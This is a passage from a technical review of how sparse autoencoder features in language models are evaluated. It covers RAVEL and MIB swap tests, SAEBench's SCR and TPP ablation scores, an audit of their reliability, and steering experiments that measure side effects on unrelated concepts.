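As a reference point, they trained MDAS together with a mask and got 0.87. SAEs score lower, but well above 0.5. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.72 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity. SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token, far more than researchers normally allow, also tended to score higher. Karvonen and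 colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs may have to combine several concepts in each latent.

A good score doesn't require each attribute to have its own latent, because the mask can select any number of latents. Feature splitting and absorption may therefore not lower the score. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training penalty that reduced both problems in BatchTopK SAEs, but their RAVEL scores stayed about the same. In the terms of earlier sections, the benchmark tests whether a group of latents is modular but doesn't test completeness.

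*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares SAEs with other kinds of feature on RAVEL's questions about a city's continent, country and language. Half of the test prompts are about the attribute that the swap should change, and half are about a different attribute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer for each entry. The last row is from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later competition based on the benchmark.

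| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over SAE features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask over principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask over neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a nonlinear function | 89 | 79 | 79 |

On language, choosing among SAE features was no better than swapping everything, and on all three attributes it was worse than choosing among neurons. Results on Gemma-2 were similar, except that SAE features matched neurons on continent and language. The SAEs were public ones, trained by other researchers for general use. These scores aren't comparable with SAEBench's, since the two benchmarks use different prompts, SAEs and training procedures, but in both, SAE features score well below directions that DAS learns for the task.

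### Training on the test

DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from swaps with known correct answers, and the benchmark then scores it on more swaps of the same kind. An SAE learns its features without seeing these answers. *MIB* therefore treats DAS as a "skyline", an upper reference point for how well linear features could do, rather than a fair competitor.

Even the skyline may not describe the model, because a powerful enough method could learn to produce the right answers itself instead of finding where the model stores them. Testing on held-out data guards against the simplest form of this, in which the method memorises the training cities. Such a method would fail on new cities, but MDAS still achieved a Cause of 57.1 and an Iso of 89.8 on them. Its failure on unseen verbs also shows that training on swaps doesn't guarantee success.

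Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities at random, so a city in a test pair could also appear in training pairs. DAS's country feature at layer 1 covered about three quarters of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, which may be enough to fit each of the 40 cities individually. DAS's score of 94 is therefore weaker evidence that the model stores country and continent separately than a similar score on unseen cities would be.

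This concern is greater for more flexible methods. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses both the tokens and the directions to swap. The method achieved the best results on RAVEL with Llama3-8B at the time. But such a network could score well without isolating the attribute, by comparing the attribute it has to change with the one the base prompt asks about, then swapping everything if they match and nothing if they don't. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt. They also restrict each edit to a linear subspace, which in their chosen setting has 128 dimensions out of the model's 4,096.

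The competition entry in the last row of the table dropped the restriction to linear features and scored up to 15 points higher than DAS. Arad and colleagues call for further checks on such results, citing Sutter and coauthors' finding that nonlinear methods are expressive enough to locate potentially any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. DAS can only choose directions, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

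The objection also applies to SAEs when the mask is trained on swaps. SAEBench's mask selects from thousands of latents and is trained on the same two quantities that make up the final score. With 320 active latents, Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder reached 0.78, while fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74. This suggests that much of the score can come from the mask, although the soft-frozen directions are only partly random.

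## Deleting features: the SAEBench scores and an audit of them

A RAVEL swap can change the model's answer by moving a few influential latents, even if many others also carry the attribute. Ablation, which sets latents to zero, is stricter because it removes a concept only if the researcher has found every latent that represents it. If three latents carry gender and a researcher ablates two, the third still carries it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore based two of the scores in SAEBench, their suite of tests for SAEs, on ablation. Both scores depend on whether a small set of latents captures the whole concept (completeness) and whether ablating that set leaves other concepts intact (isolation).

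Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the two scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Both depend on how ablating latents changes the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts a concept from the SAE's output. Because the language model's later layers never run, SCR takes six minutes per SAE and TPP takes two, compared with 45 for RAVEL, but the scores measure an effect on a probe and not on the model's answers. The probe also isn't retrained after the ablation, so a new probe might still find the concept in the remaining latents.

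### Spurious correlation removal

Suppose a probe must tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. It can succeed by detecting profession, gender or both. SCR measures how well ablating an SAE's gender latents corrects this bias. It automates SHIFT, a method by Marks and coauthors in which a person inspects the features that a classifier relies on and deletes the irrelevant ones. The steps are:

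1. Train the biased probe on male professors and female nurses only.
2. Train a second probe to detect gender.
3. Rank the latents by their attribution to the gender probe, ignoring sign, and ablate the top $N$.
4. Measure how accurately the biased probe now identifies profession on a balanced set, which also contains female professors and male nurses.

The attribution of latent $i$ is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-})$$

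where $d_i$ is the direction the latent writes, $w$ is the probe's weights, and $\bar a_i^{+}$ and $\bar a_i^{-}$ are the latent's average values on texts with and without the concept. For example, a latent with $d_i \cdot w = 0.5$ that averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's has an attribution of 1. A latent with a larger product of 0.8 that averages 2.1 and 2.0 has an attribution of only 0.08, because it hardly distinguishes the two groups.

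The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe is 60 per cent accurate, the oracle is 90 per cent accurate and the ablation raises accuracy to 75 per cent, the score is 0.5. If accuracy instead falls to 54 per cent because the ablated latents also carry information about profession, the score is −0.2. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the unwanted signal.

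The score depends on the probe's initial bias. In the balanced set, gender and profession correspond to the same label for half of the biographies and to opposite labels for the rest. When the labels differ, the probe's answer matches only one of them, so its accuracies for gender and profession average at most 75 per cent. In the 2024 experiments, a probe on the small model Pythia-70M was 77 per cent accurate for gender and 72 per cent for profession. The best ablation raised its accuracy for profession to 91 per cent and lowered its accuracy for gender to 52 per cent, close to chance.

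On Gemma-2-2B, the probe relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the test and ablated profession latents to improve its accuracy on gender. How much the probe relied on each signal also depended on how they trained it. With a large batch size (the number of texts per training step), the probe's accuracy on gender fell below 55 per cent, which left almost no gender bias to remove.

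Gender may also be an unusually easy concept to delete, because a few words carry much of it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* re-examined the original experiment, in which Marks and coauthors ablated 55 features from various parts of a model. Ablating all 55 gave an accuracy of 88.5 per cent, and ablating only the 10 at the embedding layer, where the model first represents each token, gave 85.6 per cent. Deleting gender-related tokens from the training texts also produced an unbiased classifier. A high SCR on biographies may therefore mean only that an SAE has latents for words such as "she", not that it has isolated a more abstract concept of gender.

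### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to correlate. TPP works with any texts sorted into classes, such as the biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers:

1. For each class, train a probe to distinguish its texts from a mixture of the others.
2. For each class, select the $N$ latents with the highest positive attribution to its probe.
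3. Ablate one class's latents at a time and measure the accuracy of every probe.
4. Subtract the average drop for the other classes' probes from the average drop for the intended ones.

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the latents chosen for class $i$. Then

$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

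(The formula in SAEBench's appendix has the accuracies in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but the published scores are positive.) Here are invented accuracies for three classes:

| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Accountant | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Attorney | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
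| Dentist | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The intended probes lose 0.25, 0.22 and 0.34 in accuracy, an average of 0.27. The six other drops average about 0.02, so TPP is 0.25. The highest realistic score here would be about 0.42, because accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task rarely falls much below 0.5. A score near 0 can mean either that the ablation barely affected any probe or that it damaged all of them about equally.

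Both scores also depend on $N$, the number of latents ablated. Ablating 20 latents leaves much of a concept in place if the SAE spreads it over 40, and deletes 19 latents unnecessarily if a single latent carries it. Karvonen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results, because a person could reasonably inspect that many. The differences between types of SAE were similar from 5 to 50 but not at 500.

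### What the suite found

SAEBench contains eight tests, which cover four abilities:

| Ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Detecting concepts | Sparse probing, absorption |
| Interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active |
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations |
| Disentanglement | SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning |

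(The unlearning test pushes latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values, then checks whether the model answers questions on that subject worse but questions on other subjects as well as before.)

Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs they had trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs came in seven types and three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with roughly 20 to 1,000 latents active per token. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

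Among the largest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. Their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction and also scored worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The remaining types, most of them designed to improve reconstruction, often had similar scores on the other tests. Better reconstruction therefore didn't reliably bring better disentanglement.

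The Matryoshka SAEs had less advantage, or none, in smaller dictionaries, and their advantage often disappeared above 200 active latents. They had no advantage on SCR for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work well.

Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and more interpretable latents, but most types of SAE scored worse on SCR and absorption as dictionary size increased. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR with size. The public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also scored worse on SCR, TPP and absorption at larger sizes.

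Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline to feature splitting. If a larger dictionary splits gender among many latents, ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. Matryoshka training counteracts this by encouraging general latents as well as specific ones.

A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. A test of this that varied $N$ gave mixed results. SAEs without a Matryoshka structure still did worse when they were larger, except for ReLU SAEs, which improved. The larger SAEs may also have needed more training data than the smaller ones.

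Some of the results already suggested problems with the ablation scores:

- SCR was usually highest with 20 to 200 active latents, while TPP favoured more than 400, although the two tests are closely related.
- TPP was higher for SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights than for SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with, so the scores may not be comparable.
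- In the 2024 experiments, an untrained SAE had also done fairly well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that this was because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once.

### Scoring the same SAE again

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench that covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, the interpretability test and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of sparse probing uses five datasets, and the second, called sae-probes, uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Chanin checked whether the scores are repeatable, whether they improve as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the ground truth on synthetic data.

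To measure repeatability, Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed of the test. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column shows how much the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ to be significant at the 95 per cent level. Since the standard deviation $s$ is estimated from five runs, this threshold is $t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$.

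| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 20 latents ablated | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
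| TPP, 20 latents ablated | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.063 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

SAEBench's main results use 20 ablated latents. At that setting, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the TPP score itself, partly because TPP is close to 0 when few latents are ablated. In absolute terms, TPP at 50 latents is about as noisy as RAVEL's Cause score. RAVEL's combined score is much less noisy than Cause or Iso alone, presumably because a mask that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs other attributes more often, so the two errors partly cancel.

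TPP was less noisy on other models. At 50 latents, its coefficient of variation was 7.3 per cent for an SAE on GPT-2 and 5.7 per cent for one on Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging five runs per SAE would lower the table's smallest reliable difference for TPP at 50 latents from 0.083 to about 0.03.

SCR is repeatable enough to detect the larger differences between types of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40 per cent on some tests, particularly SCR and absorption. A 30 per cent lead over an SAE that scores 0.26 on SCR is about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.031, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

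### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 27 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved. TPP improved for all four SAEs when 10 or fewer latents were ablated, but both TPP and SCR declined for all four when 50 or more were ablated. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR declined even at 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

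In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, both ablation scores increased on average during training. The two results may be compatible. The 2024 SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens and gained most of their SCR in the first 20 million, while Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million, so the scores may rise quickly and then slowly fall.

Chanin treats a score's decline during training as a clear fault in the score. But SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, not disentanglement, so an SAE could get worse at separating concepts while its reconstruction improves. Karvonen and colleagues noted in an early release of SAEBench that absorption increases with training time. A falling SCR might therefore reflect a real decline in disentanglement. This is less likely given that the other scores improve, but the training curves alone aren't enough to tell.

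Chanin also tested whether the scores could distinguish SAEs with only a small difference in design, by training four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many initial blocks of latents, each a different size, the SAE had to reconstruct its input from at each training step. Only seven of 34 scores varied clearly more between variants than chance would explain. Four of these were among the suite's basic measurements, such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of sae-probes. With 10 latents ablated, the variant with the best SCR score was different for every seed, as was the variant with the best TPP score.

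That last result is weak evidence by itself, since random scores would produce three different winners about 38 per cent of the time. The variants may also have been equally good at separating concepts, in which case none of them should consistently score highest. Still, someone who tests a small change to an SAE with one training run could easily mistake a chance difference in scores for an improvement.

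### Agreement with known features

Synthetic data offer a more direct test. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench-16k and used its synthetic features to build artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and SynthSAEBench's two measures of true quality, one for feature directions and one for feature firing. A good score should correlate positively with at least one of them.

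| Score | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with true firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents ablated | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 100 latents ablated | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | +0.60 | −0.49 |

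With 10 latents ablated, SCR ranks SAEs nearly as well as sparse probing does, but with 500 it tends to rank better SAEs below worse ones. Chanin also included a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 latents have exactly the right directions and fire exactly when they should. Even with 10 latents ablated, SCR seriously misranked this dictionary, placing it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept. The test ablates at least 10, and the extra ones may carry information the probe needs. When the test ablates 500, it deletes an eighth of the dictionary. If an SAE spread the unwanted concept over many latents, fewer of these deletions would remove unrelated latents, so the SAE could score higher because it is less disentangled.

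TPP improves during training when 10 latents are ablated, but it is then unrelated to the quality of the SAE's directions. When 500 are ablated, it correlates with that quality but declines during training. At both settings, it correlates negatively with accurate firing. It also agreed better with the true directions when the classes came from rare features that the SAEs were too small to represent (+0.42 at 10 latents) than when they came from features the SAEs could represent (−0.03).

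Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data. At 10 latents, SCR's correlation with the true directions ranged from +0.90 when the features' strengths varied more to −0.10 when features were active more often. However, each variant had only five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. The range therefore suggests that SCR is unstable but doesn't measure how unstable.

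### Which scores depend on what a feature writes

Chanin also separates what a latent detects from what it does by keeping a Gemma Scope SAE's encoder but shuffling its output directions among the latents. Each latent is then active on the same inputs but writes an unrelated direction. A second control has random weights but the same number of active latents. Both ablation scores use 10 latents here.

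| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores can't detect the shuffling, because they use only the latents' activity. SCR and RAVEL detect it easily. TPP also falls, but the drop is less convincing because TPP's standard deviation for the original SAE is 0.029.

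Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and calls sae-probes the most reliable test in the audit. But sae-probes can't show whether changing a latent would change only one concept. Of the audited tests that intervene on latents, only RAVEL's combined score remains on the recommended list.

### What remains of the 2025 conclusions

| Conclusion from SAEBench | Support outside SCR and TPP | Support from SCR and TPP |
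|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best | Absorption, RAVEL and, weakly, sparse probing | SCR and TPP |
| Most types separate concepts worse as dictionaries grow | Absorption | SCR, and TPP for Gemma Scope |
| Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better disentanglement | Absorption and RAVEL | SCR and TPP |
| Disentanglement benefits from more than 400 active latents | RAVEL | TPP |

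The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker but still reasonable. They had less absorption and higher RAVEL scores, and these results don't depend on SCR or TPP. Their lead on TPP is little evidence that they are better, but their lead on SCR is some evidence, because SCR correlated positively with true quality when 20 or fewer latents were ablated.

The conclusion about dictionary size should be narrower. The finding that absorption increases with size doesn't depend on the ablation scores. But the broader claim that disentanglement gets worse as dictionaries grow depends largely on SCR, as does the claim that it improves with size in Matryoshka SAEs. Feature splitting could still lead a researcher to miss some of a concept's latents, but a low SCR doesn't by itself show that this has happened.

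When Karvonen and colleagues first released SAEBench in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer types. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the earlier result arose because many latents in those SAEs were never active. The audit didn't examine the absorption or unlearning tests, one of which provides the main remaining evidence on dictionary size.

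Chanin also could not compare RAVEL with known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model to answer questions about real entities. The interpretability test has the same limitation because it needs natural text. RAVEL's scores are repeatable and improve during training, but they could still measure the wrong thing. That possibility is serious because Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoders matched trained SAEs on RAVEL.

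The training experiments used only Gemma-2-2B, and the comparison with known features used synthetic data in which every feature is a linear direction. SCR and TPP might therefore perform better or worse on other models. Chanin also tested them only as SAEBench configures them, with two datasets each. More datasets might reduce the noise in their scores, as they seem to have done for sparse probing, but wouldn't prevent SCR from ranking a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones.

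## Steering one concept and watching the others

SAEBench selects latents separately for each test, so a good probing score and a poor editing score may come from different latents in the same dictionary. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by running correlational and interventional tests on the same features, using text labelled for several concepts.

### Four concepts with a controlled correlation

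The sentences from Mueller and colleagues' grammar vary in voice and tense (two values each), sentiment (three) and domain (four), which makes eleven concept values. In the main experiments, they correlated positive sentiment with the science domain by repeating sentences that have both. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1 in the training data for the methods they compared. The 1,007 test sentences had no built-in correlations.

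The researchers used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and kept their weights fixed. For each model, they trained ReLU, TopK and SpADE SAEs, as well as sparse shift autoencoders. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of activations. The researchers compared these methods with public SAEs trained on ordinary text, the model's raw activations, and linear probes trained on the labels.

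More than 40 per cent of the ReLU SAEs' latents were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4 per cent (Pythia) and 0.6 per cent (Gemma) for the TopK SAEs. The ReLU results may therefore provide little evidence about the much sparser SAEs that researchers normally use.

### High disentanglement, low completeness

To compute MCC, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated most with each concept value in the training data, then measured that correlation on the test sentences. This avoids two of the biases that Joshi and colleagues described. Chance matches in the training data don't carry over to new sentences, and because the concepts are uncorrelated in the test sentences, a feature that mixes two concepts doesn't look like a feature for only one of them.

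Probes scored well above all the SAEs until the training correlation reached 0.9, when the probes' scores dropped sharply. Sparse shift autoencoders and TopK SAEs were the best unsupervised methods. SpADE's scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5, and those of sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even at 1. The result at 1 is surprising because sparse shift autoencoders can separate only concepts that vary separately. MCC is an average over all the concepts, so a loss on the two correlated values might not show in it.

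The DCI-ES scores help explain why the MCCs were far from perfect. All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features predicted one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. The accuracy of a k-sparse probe typically levelled off at about ten features, though on ReLU SAEs it was still improving at that point.

The SAEs scored higher on disentanglement than the raw activations. Part of that gap may come from the SAEs' size, since Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement rises with the number of latents even when every latent is a mixture.

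Mueller and colleagues used these scores to predict that steering one feature might fail to change its concept, because each concept was spread over several features. They also predicted that it would rarely change other concepts, because the features were so specific.

### Steering the best feature for each concept

They tested the prediction like this:

1. For each concept value, take the feature that correlates most with it.
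2. Set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data, and leave the other features alone.
3. Decode the result, add back the SAE's reconstruction error, and run the rest of the model.
4. Apply linear probes to the final layer and record how much the log-odds of every concept value change.

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so increasing the log-odds by 1 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent. Adding back the reconstruction error ensures that any change comes from the steering.

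Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ after steering the feature chosen for value $i$. Two scores summarise the table of changes:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|S_{ji}|}$$

Both sums leave out all values of the concept that $i$ belongs to, since making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative. Selectivity is high if the feature for $i$ changes little else, and independence is high if the features for other concepts barely change $i$.

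Both scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. A feature that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, because the sum of side effects covers seven, eight or nine other values, depending on the feature's concept.

The table gives mean scores from the July 2026 version of Mueller and colleagues' study, with the best single score in parentheses.

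| SAE | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
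| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The prediction was wrong on both counts. Steering generally raised the log-odds of the intended value, but it also changed those of many unrelated values. Every mean selectivity is below 1. With eight other values in the sum, a selectivity of 0.3 means that the average side effect is about 40 per cent as large as the intended effect. At 0.84, the best mean in the table, it is about 15 per cent. A few individual features did much better than the means.

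More correlation in the training data lowered both scores for TopK on Pythia but raised both on Gemma. When Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, steering again changed unrelated concepts.

They also looked at the text that steered models generated. Without steering, Gemma continued the opening of a fairy tale with an anecdote about a box of pencils. When they steered the science feature of an SAE trained without the correlation, the story was about a girl with a congenital heart defect. With an SAE trained on perfectly correlated concepts, the girl was also brave, which suggests that the feature had picked up some positive sentiment.

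### Why additive effects can still spill over

One possible cause of the side effects is that features interfere with one another inside the network. To check for this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately and then together. They call the features disjoint if the effects add up:

$$\Delta_j(f_1, f_2) = \Delta_j(f_1) + \Delta_j(f_2)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in the log-odds of value $j$. They repeated this at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the table.

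Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose steering had these effects on log-odds:

| Feature steered | Science | Positive | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Positive | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Both | +2.8 | +3.1 | −0.6 |

The last row equals the sum of the other two, so the features are disjoint. But the science feature's selectivity is only $2.0/(1.5 + 1.0) = 0.8$, and steering it increases the text's positivity nearly as much as steering the sentiment feature does.

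Additivity is weaker evidence that the features occupy separate subspaces than Mueller and colleagues suggest. If the layers after the SAE respond roughly linearly, the effects of any two directions will add up, even if the directions are identical. Additivity is close to guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because the researchers trained them on the final layer, which is also the probes' input, and a linear probe's output is a linear function of its input. The test does rule out interactions between features as the source of the side effects.

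### Limits of the experiment

The study uses four concepts in sentences generated from a grammar, which is a narrow sample of language. Mueller and colleagues chose this setup to get exact labels, and they say the study is meant to investigate why steering fails, not to estimate how often it does.

The probes are another weakness, because some of the side effects they measured may be their own errors. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance on the others, which the researchers take as evidence that the side effects come from the features. But setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations unlike any the probes were trained on. A tense probe could respond to a direction that never varied independently in its training data, even if the tense of the model's text would stay the same.

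The intervention also steers one feature very strongly, although a concept is typically spread over about ten. The study doesn't test whether steering all ten more gently would have fewer side effects or more.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Mueller and colleagues report that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in 2025 little overlap between the features that best detect a concept in the input and those that best make the model express it. If so, choosing a feature by its correlation with the input will usually pick the wrong one for steering.

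Mueller and colleagues tested this by choosing features a second way, using gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change a probe's output. Steering these features had larger effects but still changed unrelated concepts, so a poor choice of features is not the whole explanation.

A feature's effect may also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deleted the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. Each deletion gives a direction in the space of token scores. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are these directions, scaled to length 1, their agreement is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

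$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A feature that always pushes the output the same way has a $C$ near 1. If $C$ is low, the effects may still follow a simpler pattern, such as lying within a few dimensions. The researchers tested for several such patterns.

The experiments used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Some features came from RAVEL's question about which country a city is in. Others came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or translating a word into the language indicated by examples.

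| Features | Tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions or similar | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent tasks | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| City's country | 10,632 | 25 | 2,058 | 8,549 |

When Hoang and colleagues deleted nine prompt-dependent features together from a TopK SAE, accuracy on one task fell from 100 to 18 per cent. Deleting nine similarly active features left it at 94 per cent on average. Even so, a feature that helps the model copy a word can't have a fixed effect on the output, because it has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another.

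Even for facts about cities, only about 0.2 per cent of features had one consistent direction. This suggests that a feature's side effects on one set of prompts may not predict its side effects on another. The remaining features may still be usable for steering, since the experiment deleted features at their normal values, and steering a feature strongly could have a more uniform effect.

Very simple features more often produce what they detect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined features for a single word or token in six models. Deleting such features lowered the score of their own token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. But the effects were often small, and only 13 per cent of features for content nouns changed the token's score by more than 0.1. Cho and colleagues also chose the features by comparing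 the direction each one writes with the model's token embeddings, which favours features that produce the token as well as detect it.

### Whether interpretable features steer well

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, reported in its title that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A language model judges each steered response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean

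$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

so a response that fails completely on any point scores 0, and ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. The ratings for instructions and fluency penalise steering that wrecks the response. They don't reveal whether steering towards one concept also changed the tense or the sentiment.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They chose and labelled SAE features using supervision, and the SAEs then came close to *AxBench*'s reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. This suggests that *AxBench* partly measured how its SAE features had been chosen. But supervised selection needs labelled examples, and one advantage of an SAE is that its features are available without them.

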